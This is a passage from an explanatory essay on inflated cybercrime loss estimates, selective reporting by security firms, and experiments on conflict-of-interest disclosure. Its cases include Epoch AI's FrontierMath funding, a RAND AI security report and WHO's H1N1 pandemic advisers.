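Cybersecurity Ventures thus treated a possible loss of future growth over six years as a loss that cybercrime was already causing every year. Warner thinks it then doubled the figure because it expected many more people to be online. He also compared the $6 trillion with the company's $20 billion forecast for ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. The company called ransomware a top concern, but the forecast came to 0.33% of the total.

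### Why one wrong answer can add billions

McAfee's method of multiplying a survey average by a very large population can easily produce a wrong estimate, even when nobody is trying to exaggerate. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011).

When a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses in a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so every dollar a respondent reports losing adds $200,000 to the estimate. If one person who lost nothing claims to have lost $50,000, the estimate rises by $10 billion.

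Errors in cybercrime loss surveys don't roughly cancel out, as they do in many other surveys, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If someone who lost $500 reports zero, the estimate falls by $100 million, but if they report $50,000, it rises by $9.9 billion. It would take 99 people who lost $500 and reported zero to offset that one error.

Surveying more people only partly solves the problem, since most of them aren't victims and have nothing to report. If 1% of people have suffered a certain crime and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported losses may be made up, however large the survey is. Victims may also be more willing to answer. If they are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is.

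Two survey answers could have more than tripled an official estimate of identity theft losses. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, surveyed about 5,000 people in 2006 and estimated losses of $15.6 billion after excluding two answers as implausible or irrelevant. Those answers would have added $37.3 billion, bringing the total to about $53 billion, close to the agency's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. Without them, losses appeared to fall by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2006.

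Real losses may still be large. A survey can also miss the few victims who lost enormous sums, which makes its estimate too low. NIST, the US standards agency, published a complaint that some estimates assume cybercrime can't cost more than car crashes or petty theft. Unlike a burglar, who has to be in the building, a hacker can rob people anywhere in the world.

### Separating what criminals take from what defence costs

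In February 2011 the British Cabinet Office published a report by Detica, part of the defence company BAE, which put the cost of cybercrime to the country at £27 billion a year. The figure met with "derision", according to *Debunking cybercrime myths*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog to which Anderson's group contributes. The chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence then asked Anderson and others whether they could do better.

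The result was *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, who split the cost of cybercrime into three parts:

- **Direct losses** fall on the victim, such as the money a thief takes from a bank account and the time it takes to sort the account out.
- **Indirect losses** fall on society because the crime exists at all. If people stop trusting online banking, for example, banks have to keep more branches open.
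- **Defence costs** are what people spend on prevention, including antivirus software, staff training and police work.

Adding security spending to losses from crime can mislead, because every antivirus subscription then raises the "cost of cybercrime". A security company could sell more products, then quote the higher total to sell still more.

Anderson and colleagues found that crimes that exist only because of the internet directly cost a typical citizen tens of pence a year. Card fraud and similar crimes cost a few pounds, and traditional tax and welfare fraud cost a few hundred. Defending against the internet-only crimes cost far more than the criminals earned. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and made its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion blocking spam. Anderson and colleagues recommended spending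 less on antivirus software and more on catching criminals, advice an antivirus company would be unlikely to give.

They declined to add up their table because some entries were very rough and they feared that people would quote the total without the caveats. They wrote that one entry, $10 billion for companies' general defences, was probably right only to the order of magnitude. The table also has no line for stolen business secrets, which together with espionage made up £21 billion of Detica's £27 billion. Nobody could measure those losses, so leaving them out didn't show that they were small.

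Most of the same team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). They had guessed in 2012 that about half of all property crime was online, and by 2019 several victim surveys had confirmed it. They still advised spending less in anticipation of cybercrime and more on response, according to the abstract that Schneier (2019) reprinted in *The Cost of Cybercrime*.

### A new estimate in 2026

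Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime losses in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for the research nonprofit GovAI. They had to calculate 20 of these themselves from other people's data. Their interest came from AI policy. Some AI companies have treated $100 billion or more of damage as a threshold for catastrophic harm, and it is hard to judge whether AI could add that much to cybercrime losses without knowing what cybercrime already costs.

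| Estimate | Yearly cost worldwide | What Lukosiute and colleagues made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled up from complaints to the FBI | $70 billion to $630 billion | Low to moderate confidence |
| Three economic models by RAND, a think tank | $799 billion to $22.5 trillion | Very low confidence |
| eSentire, a security company | $9.5 trillion | No published method |
| Their own | About $500 billion | 90% sure it lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion |

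The top of the FBI range comes from multiplying the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported in 2024 by 10, because perhaps one victim in ten files a complaint, and then by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's. RAND never meant its models to estimate actual losses. Two of them calculate what would happen if every possible attack succeeded, and one counts all of a company's assets as exposed, including land such as a cornfield.

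Lukosiute and colleagues based their own estimate on a British government survey of 2,180 businesses. Of these, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of that group, 16% had suffered some harm, and their worst incident had cost them £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses, that is about $726 each. They tripled this to allow for lesser incidents, then multiplied by 1.4 million British employers, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by about 32 to cover the world, which gave a little under $200 billion.

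For individuals, they used a survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 in a year to six kinds of crime. After adjusting for inflation, other crimes and the rest of the world, they added about $200 billion to their estimate. The last $100 billion is for defence, half of what market research firms estimate the world spends on security. They had no data on how much of that spending goes to cleaning up after attacks, which the business survey had already counted, so they took half.

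This method has the weakness that Florêncio and Herley described. Each dollar an American respondent reported losing adds about $420,000 to the global estimate, twice as much as in the earlier example. More than three-quarters of the $49 comes from bank and card fraud, which only about 108 of the 10,000 respondents had suffered. Herley co-wrote the survey.

The calculation is also inconsistent, because its table gives the six crimes as 14% of all cybercrime against individuals but the formula divides by 30%. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion, which is still within their range. They published every step, which is the only reason a reader can find the problem, whereas McAfee did not publicly explain its multiplication for three years.

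McAfee's $1 trillion is at the very top of the new range, which makes it look less absurd than its critics suggested, although McAfee was estimating stolen intellectual property, which Lukosiute and colleagues leave out. Even a correct guess would not have made McAfee's method sound. The $10.5 trillion from Cybersecurity Ventures is more than ten times the top of the range.

### The inflated numbers survived

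McAfee eventually looked for a better method and paid the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to estimate the losses after what the announcement by CSIS (2013) called "years of guesswork". McAfee and CSIS put the cost to the United States at $100 billion a year. *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Gross, 2018) gives their worldwide estimates as $500 billion in 2014 and $600 billion in 2018. *Net Losses*, another report from the partnership, counted stolen intellectual property, financial theft and lost opportunities. McAfee's later estimates were therefore lower than its earlier figure of $1 trillion, even though they covered more kinds of loss.

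Elsewhere the corrections had little visible effect. Security consultants questioned the $1 trillion estimate within days of its release, but McAfee published it again in 2011. Before Maass and Rajagopalan's article appeared, ProPublica sent the National Security Agency several critical studies and asked whether Alexander knew of them. The agency's press office replied that his information was "appropriately sourced". Warner first challenged the $6 trillion estimate in 2017. Three years later Cybersecurity Ventures raised it to $10.5 trillion and still linked to the same Microsoft blog post. In 2026 Lukosiute and colleagues found published estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

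One reason is probably that the corrections were less useful to people giving speeches. Robert Richardson, then head of an association for security professionals, wrote in 2011 that the trillion-dollar number was "just too good to kill". Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins quoted the large figures while asking colleagues to vote for their cybersecurity bill, and "tens of pence per citizen" would not have helped them. Anderson and colleagues refused to give a total, so officials who wanted a single number could not get one from their paper.

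Hathaway and the Ministry of Defence did respond to doubts. Both had reason to look closely, because Hathaway was answering questions about a review she had run and the ministry's adviser wanted figures that would stand up to criticism.

### Which victims get a report

Security companies can also mislead by choosing which attacks to write about, even when their numbers are accurate. Officials and academics base much of their understanding of hacking on these companies' reports.

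Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on attacks against specific targets from 2009 to 2018 for *A tale of two cybers*, to see which attacks security companies choose to report. Companies had written 629 of the reports and independent research centres the other 71. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as charities, activists and journalists, and 22 made such attacks their main subject. Eight followed the use of commercial spyware, which governments buy to break into phones.

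The 13% figure doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. A better test is a single group of hackers whose targets are partly known, such as APT28, the industry's name for a group tied to Russian military intelligence. When the security company SecureWorks examined one of APT28's deceptive email campaigns in 2016, 36% of the targets belonged to civil society. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

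Security companies underreport attacks on charities, probably because charities can't afford expensive protection. The companies' reports are partly marketing, and a former Kaspersky researcher described their aim as a "PR-coup". Some of the gap would probably exist even without a marketing motive, since a security company mostly sees attacks on its own customers. National loyalties may matter too. Yoffe, Matania and Sommer found in *The rise of responsible behavior* that Western companies weigh national security as well as profit when they report on Western hackers.

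The critics also have an interest. Deibert is from Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto that investigates attacks on activists, and the study's three detailed cases all came from Citizen Lab's investigations. The study acknowledges that independent centres lean the other way, towards civil society. But the SecureWorks figure came from a company without that leaning, so it is the strongest evidence in the study.

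Selective reporting is harder to correct than a bad estimate. Someone who reads 57 accurate reports about attacks on governments and arms manufacturers can't tell that an attack on a journalist was left out. If a quarter is missing from a company's accounts, readers can notice and assume the worst, because they know a year has four.

### Evidence that rivals can check

Companies with this record also publish much better evidence, which may help explain why they have kept their influence. A good threat report describes how the hackers got in and lists the traces they left, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server they used. Other companies can check these claims by searching for the same traces on their own customers' networks. Such reports avoid a fault that Florêncio, Herley and Shostack found in much of what the industry publishes. They complained in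 *FUD* that it makes no clear claim that anyone could check, and gave as one example "exact figures for undefined quantities".

In June 2016 CrowdStrike reported on a break-in at the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. CrowdStrike blamed hackers including the group APT28, which it described as based in Russia. The next day SecureWorks, a competitor, published its own findings on APT28's deceptive emails, including the technique the group had used against Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In 2018 the US government charged Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking.

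Neither was an independent replication. SecureWorks had studied the emails, not the committee's computers, and an indictment is an accusation by a government with its own interests. SecureWorks also published only once a famous victim was in the news, which Maschmeyer and colleagues see as a sign of selective attention. Still, SecureWorks and the prosecutors blamed the same group, and prosecutors can obtain records that no company can.

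Security companies routinely test each other's technical findings because exposing a rival's mistake can win customers. If CrowdStrike had blamed the wrong hackers, for example, SecureWorks could have gained business by showing it. But Symantec had nothing to gain by correcting McAfee's $1 trillion estimate of cybercrime losses, since both companies sell the same kind of protection. Corrections to the loss estimates therefore came mostly from academics, journalists and a few researchers inside Microsoft.

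Thomas Rid, a security scholar at King's College London, praised Symantec's "outstanding work on threat analysis" but warned in the same interview that the company gains from making the world look dangerous. Officials don't always make this distinction. When Maass and Rajagopalan asked Lieberman's office about the $250 billion figure, a spokeswoman answered only that McAfee, Symantec and General Alexander were "reputable sources of information about cybersecurity".

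## What disclosing an interest does to speakers and listeners

People repeated McAfee's $1 trillion estimate even though they could have known that the company sold antivirus software. Disclosure, which means telling an audience about funding, shares, jobs or ties that could sway a judgement, is still the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. It is easy to do because nobody has to return a grant or sell any shares.

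Disclosure helps only if the speaker declares the interest that matters, and the people relying on the warning see the declaration and work out how far to adjust for it. In the earlier worked example, a listener who mistook the interested expert for the disinterested one would put the chance of serious danger at 69%, and a perfect disclosure would lower that to 28%. But the right adjustment depends on how often the expert raises false alarms, and no disclosure form includes that rate.

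This listener trusts the expert less but judges the danger more accurately. People who say disclosure "works" may mean that it makes speakers more careful, makes listeners more accurate, or raises trust, and experiments show that these effects don't always occur together.

### Advice about jars of coins

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full figures. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators, who earned more for accurate guesses, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value.

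Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only half of those advisers' estimators about this incentive.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
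| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse by about $4 a jar. Estimators relied on the advice slightly less, but not by enough to offset the decline in its quality, so their errors grew.

The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only by accident. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, and inflated advice pushed the average back up while individual guesses became more scattered. An estimator who sensibly marked down inflated advice could therefore end up further from the truth.

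A second experiment in the dissertation, with 261 participants, mostly avoided this problem. Estimators kept the same adviser for four rounds and judged the prices of real Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. When conflicted advisers had to write out their interest by hand, their suggestions rose from about $236,000 to $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more than they did without disclosure, but the advice had risen by $19,000. Their earnings fell from $1.37 a round to $0.87.

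Cain offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, as the experts did in the cheap talk example. Or they may feel freer to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the adviser could not see them refuse. It probably matters more, then, for a minister meeting a virologist in person than for a television viewer, who can ignore the advice unobserved.

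### When disclosure made advisers more careful

Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect and listeners got feedback (Koch and Schmidt), when listeners could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and when medical advisers worked under a norm of putting patients first (Sah).

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it, so feedback showed that they had lied. Listeners in Church and Kuang's experiment could ask for bad advice to be punished, and whenever they did, the punishment was certain. Real advisers usually face more uncertainty and often believe their own biased advice.

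Cain has a stake in this argument, having run the studies that the newer ones challenge. The article declares no conflicts of interest, which is normal, since disclosure forms rarely cover an author's hope of being proved right. But in another coin-jar experiment, reputation also failed to make disclosure work. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

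The disagreement is useful because some warnings are easier to check than others. A security company reporting on a particular attack is in roughly the position of Koch and Schmidt's advisers, since rivals can check its report. A company estimating the world's losses from cybercrime is more like the advisers with the coin jars, because the plausible range is enormous and nobody will announce the right answer. Forecasts of pandemics or AI catastrophe are mostly hard to check too, so there is little reason to expect disclosure alone to make forecasters more careful.

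### How doctors and reviewers respond

In a 2012 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors adjust for a declared interest. They asked 269 specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of three trials of made-up drugs. They randomly varied whether the methods were of low, medium or high rigour, and whether the summary listed the funder as the National Institutes of Health, listed it as a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, or listed no funder.

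The doctors recognised good methods and gave them more credit. They also rated industry-funded trials lower, even on rigour, although the stated funding had no bearing on the methods described. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

NEJM's editor objected that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, defended the sceptical doctors. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, and the trials it publishes will still look rigorous.

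*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for both sides. It combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was very large in observational studies, which follow patients without assigning treatments, and much smaller in randomised trials. Doctors who apply the same discount to everything a company funds will therefore probably trust its randomised trials too little and its observational studies too much. Part of the gap may not be bias, if companies pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed.

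Unlike Kesselheim's doctors, the Dutch psychiatrists in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* didn't know that the study was about funding, and they responded differently. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent each psychiatrist one summary of an invented drug trial, and 395 completed the survey. Those who saw an industry funding statement rated the trial's credibility 4.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.76 among those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet when asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists gave 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

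Even peer reviewers, whose job is to find fault, may not adjust for disclosed conflicts. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts, in which only some reviewers saw the authors' full conflict statements. The reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them, but the trial found no effect on any rating of quality. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), a university news report, suggests that reviewers lacked clear guidance on how to use the information.

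Doctors seem to discount industry-funded research when something draws their attention to the funding, but often don't otherwise. That is a problem for warnings, because hardly anyone who reads a news report also reads the funding statement of the research behind it.

### What it costs to declare an interest

When people do notice a conflict of interest, they trust the research less. Barrios and colleagues gave economists and a representative sample of 1,500 Americans short descriptions of research findings, asked how much they believed each one, and then revealed a conflict. Trust fell by 28% on average, and for the economics findings it fell by 34% among the public and 25% among leading economists. The percentages are approximate because the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall, for example.

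The size of the payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44%. Control over the research mattered more. When a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but when it waived that right, trust rose by 12%.

People were also more forgiving of conflicts of interest like their own. When a paper on financial trading came from someone who had taken $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 36% among economists who study industries but by only 15% among those who study finance. If the same is true in other fields, AI researchers may be poor judges of how much money from the AI industry should worry everyone else.

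The fall in trust when a paper discloses a conflict understates how much readers discount conflicted work, because they already suspected a conflict was possible. Suppose readers value a paper without a conflict at 100 and a paper with one at 61, and 39% of papers have one, roughly as Barrios and colleagues estimated for a leading economics journal. A paper of unknown status is then worth 0.39 × 61 + 0.61 × 100, or about 85. When its author declares a conflict, its value drops from 85 to 61, a fall of 28%, although readers value it 39% less than a paper without a conflict.

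In symbols, if *d* is the full discount on a conflicted paper and *p* the share of papers with a conflict, the fall on disclosure is:

1 − (1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

This is why voluntary disclosure can immediately lower trust. An author who says nothing keeps the 85, while one who discloses an interest gets 61. Readers could remove that advantage by assuming the worst about authors who say nothing, but many assume those authors have nothing to disclose.

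Kimin Eom of the Australian National University reports from an American study that financial motives also reduce trust in scientists more generally. In *Public Trust in Science*, Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026) reviewed 124 studies. In one, people rated scientists at private companies as less benevolent than those at public universities, but no less expert. Another found that few people strongly distrust climate scientists, but those who are skeptical often suspect them of wanting research funds.

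### When the interest comes out later

The choice between disclosing an interest and hiding it depends on how likely discovery is and how much more harm it would do than disclosure, though advisers on reputation usually recommend confessing early. Suppose that discovery would cut the paper's value to 20, an invented figure. An author who keeps quiet then does better on average if the chance of discovery is below about 37%. Concealment is more tempting when readers are trusting. If they treat silence as proof of a clean record, so that the paper starts at 100, the threshold rises to about 49%.

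Mostly indirect evidence suggests that speakers lose more trust when others discover their interest than when they disclose it themselves. Iordanou and colleagues describe an experiment in which scientists who disclosed a flaw in their own work gained trust, especially in their integrity. In another, scientists seemed more trustworthy when they raised the ethical problems of their research themselves than when another expert did. But neither experiment involved payments, and neither first hid something and then revealed it. Barrios and colleagues told participants that authors had disclosed nearly all the conflicts, so their results show the damage from disclosing a conflict rather than from being caught hiding one.

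Being caught hiding an interest plausibly damages trust more than disclosing it, since it gives listeners a reason to doubt the speaker's honesty as well as the result. Real cases, such as those involving pandemic advisers, are hard to learn from because so much else affected trust at the same time.

A late disclosure may also badly damage the speaker's reputation without correcting listeners' judgement of the warning. Cain cites research showing that people go on believing things after learning that the evidence for them was worthless.

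Only 2% of the economists surveyed by Barrios and colleagues thought that academic economists disclose their conflicts properly, and that suspicion also harms honest economists.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, kept mostly secret so that AI models can't learn the answers in advance. The nonprofit Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

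Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only around the time of that announcement, in a revised version of its paper, where few people would have looked. In January 2025, after complaints online, it acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written them hadn't known that OpenAI was funding the work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

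Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. It would have been less useful to people trying to interpret the 25% score, because they needed a test, not just the knowledge that a company had seen the questions, to work out how many points to take off. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The model and the set of problems had both changed, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating.

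The episode evidently didn't ruin Epoch AI, which still has OpenAI as a client and Coefficient Giving as its main donor. That is little evidence of what everyone else thinks of its benchmarks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) has since proposed that organisations testing AI models publish a statement of their financial incentives.

### RAND's instructions to reviewers

The think tank RAND handled a similar problem much better in July 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies, and two of the three co-founded it and own shares. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

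The conflict statement at the front identifies which recommendations could expand each company's market and discloses that Irregular helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. With that information, a reader can see that five of the ten most important priorities match something the two companies sell, including audits of AI companies and permission systems for AI agents. More than 20 outside leaders and experts supplied the rankings, so the overlap doesn't show that the authors steered them, but readers know which priorities to examine more closely.

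Many disclosures are less useful. In another RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that operating income and philanthropic gifts paid for the work, that donors have no influence over findings, and that a list of donors is online. A reader would have to look up the donors and guess which conclusions they might like. Even the better statement doesn't discuss the author from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, although the list of authors gives that affiliation.

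RAND also gave the statement to its peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the recommendations. It asked them whether the methods could have favoured the conflicted authors, and whether the evidence supported recommendations of that strength. Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research that telling reviewers about conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny". John and colleagues found no such effect in their trial, but their reviewers had no clear guidance on how to use the statements, whereas RAND's had two specific questions to answer. Such questions might well make disclosure more effective, but testing that would take another trial. RAND's statement doesn't include the reviewers' answers.

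## Undisclosed interests among pandemic advisers and virus researchers

RAND printed its authors' interests at the front of their report. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked its scientific advisers on pandemic flu to declare their interests but did not publish the declarations. By the time journalists found some of these interests, a mild pandemic had left governments with billions of dollars' worth of unused medicine, and critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the warning.

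### Advice to stockpile

In October 2002 WHO brought flu experts to Geneva to work on guidelines for using vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic. Representatives of two drug companies, Roche and Aventis Pasteur, attended. WHO published the guidelines in 2004, advising countries considering antivirals that they would "need to stockpile in advance" because supplies were so limited.

Fred Hayden wrote the section on antivirals. In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, a report for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Cohen and Carter (2010) found that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting at the time. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other sections, had also taken fees from makers of flu drugs.

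Hayden said experts had filled in declaration forms for the 2002 meeting, and Monto and Nicholson said WHO always required them. Monto and Nicholson had also declared their payments in medical journals. But WHO published none of this with the guidelines, and in 2010 the office of its director-general, Margaret Chan, refused to release the forms. Steven Miles, a bioethicist, said in the CIDRAP News article *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010) that declaring payments in a journal was not enough, because health officials in a country like Nepal might not have access to it.

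Experts without Roche's money might have given the same advice. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered Relenza, a rival to Tamiflu, its advisory committee voted 13 to 4 against approval. The drug had worked no better than a placebo in patients who also took remedies such as paracetamol. FDA managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the agency's statistician for Relenza, told Cohen and Carter that the managers wanted a drug to be available if a pandemic came, and that "it wasn't a scientific decision". European regulators found that Tamiflu had a clear but unimpressive effect, and that the trials had not shown that it prevented serious complications.

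The regulators' experts doubted the drugs, while officials worried about a pandemic wanted them available. Hayden could have recommended stockpiling for the same reason as the FDA managers. But governments about to spend heavily on Tamiflu would have wanted to know who was paying him, if only so they could get a second opinion.

### A committee without names

In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", began spreading in Mexico and the United States. WHO set up an Emergency Committee of 15 members and an adviser. On the committee's advice, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared an international health emergency on 25 April and a pandemic on 11 June.

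WHO named only the chair, John Mackenzie, and said that secrecy protected the others from outside influence. Mackenzie had worked with WHO during the SARS outbreak and remembered pressure from governments, drug companies and makers of diagnostic tests. But Mara (2010) reports in *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* that he said nobody from the drug industry had approached him in 2009, even though his was the only name outsiders knew. That suggests WHO could have named the others without exposing them to much lobbying.

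WHO already published the names of its permanent vaccine advisers and summaries of their interests. David Salisbury, who chaired that group, said journalists had personally abused its members over decisions that the anonymous committee had advised on.

The early evidence about H1N1 was frightening. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. But most people who caught the virus never needed hospital treatment. In May 2009, WHO edited a web page that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The old wording had been about bird flu, a much deadlier virus, and WHO's official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a disease had spread. But WHO didn't explain the edit, and critics thought it had changed the definition to suit itself.

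### The accusation and the defence

Cohen and Carter published their investigation in June 2010. The same week, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, approved a report in which the British MP Paul Flynn called the pandemic response an "unjustified scare". More than 800 news outlets covered the journalists' findings, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO welcomes Bureau investigation*.

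In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the full Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted money and unjustified fear, and said that secrecy had raised concerns about the drug industry's "possible influence". Flynn went further and speculated in the Daily Mail about "a very profitable conspiracy".

The most specific suspicion concerned contracts under which some governments had agreed to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic. Cohen and Carter wrote that a key question was whether the manufacturers, which had invested about $4 billion, had supporters on the secret committee who pressed for the declaration.

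Butler replied in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* that Britain, France, Canada and several other countries had placed large vaccine orders weeks before the pandemic declaration on 11 June. The United States had ordered $649 million of the vaccine's active ingredient and $283 million of an additive on 22 May. Cohen and Carter conceded, "You are absolutely right."

The declaration therefore can't have caused those orders. Butler also concluded that the Emergency Committee could not have influenced the orders in any way, which goes too far. On 25 April, almost four weeks before the American order, the committee had advised Chan to declare an international emergency, and that advice may well have encouraged governments to buy.

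Michael Osterholm, who runs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, defended the 2004 guidelines. He pointed out that 22 scientists and officials had contributed, so three of them could hardly have dictated the result. He added that few people had studied flu antivirals and most of those had worked with the companies that made the drugs, so to exclude them would be "to exclude the universe of expertise".

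This is a good argument for listening to Hayden, but a weaker one for having him write the recommendation. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion, suggested that WHO consult experts with company ties but keep them off the committees that decide. Hayden could then have explained the trials to people with no connection to Roche, and they would have written the recommendation.

### What the Fineberg review found

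WHO asked a committee of 29 experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, to review its handling of the pandemic. At first the committee didn't look very independent. Cohen and Carter counted 13 members who were on the list of experts that WHO draws on for emergency advice. One of them was Mackenzie, whose own committee was under review, and he resigned before the review finished.

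The reviewers did have unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents, and they heard evidence in front of reporters. They interviewed critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor, as well as drug company executives. Their report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), had two main findings about conflicts of interest:

- They found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions.
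- They found that WHO had no adequate procedures for disclosing and managing its advisers' conflicts, and that its secrecy had fed suspicion.

The BMJ's own news story, *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled* (Zarocostas, 2011), opened with the poor management and mentioned the lack of commercial influence in its third paragraph. WHO's defenders would presumably have reversed the order.

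Both findings can be true. WHO could have been careless in guarding against company influence even if companies did not influence its decisions, and that carelessness would make it harder to convince the public that they hadn't.

The finding of no influence is stronger for lobbying than for unconscious bias. Documents and interviews might well have revealed a company lobbying the committee, but probably not that years of friendly work with Roche had made an adviser slightly too confident in Tamiflu, since the adviser might not have known it either. The reviewers also emailed the Emergency Committee about its work, and eight of the 15 members and one adviser replied. None reported any outside pressure, but they were partly vouching for themselves.

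The timing of the declaration is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about their motives. If vaccine makers had been steering the committee, it would be expected to declare a pandemic as early as it could. Instead, WHO waited until the virus was unmistakably spreading in several regions. Some of the members who replied thought the declaration came too late, and none thought it came too early. Mackenzie recalled that several governments had made an "impassioned plea" in May for WHO to hold off.

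The timing doesn't help settle whether payments affected the 2004 advice on stockpiling. Roche was paying Hayden while he wrote about a type of drug the company sold, a much closer connection than any that came to light in 2009.

The reviewers thought critics had overlooked a simpler explanation for WHO's response, which is that public health officials would rather overreact than let people die. This explanation clears WHO of corruption, but people who hear its warnings should still take that preference into account, because officials who have it will raise more false alarms than others, even if no company pays them.

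### What WHO changed

WHO published the committee's names and interests on 10 August 2010, the day it declared the pandemic over. Its *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* page lists declared interests for six people.

| Person | Declared interest |
|---|---|
| Arnold Monto | Consulting for five drug companies, under $10,000 each, and a company grant to his research unit |
| Nancy Cox | Money for her unit from the drug industry's international federation |
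| John Wood | Contract research by his unit for four companies and the same federation |
| Maria Zambon | Contract work in her laboratory for vaccine makers |
| Claude Thibeault | Medical adviser to the airlines' trade association |
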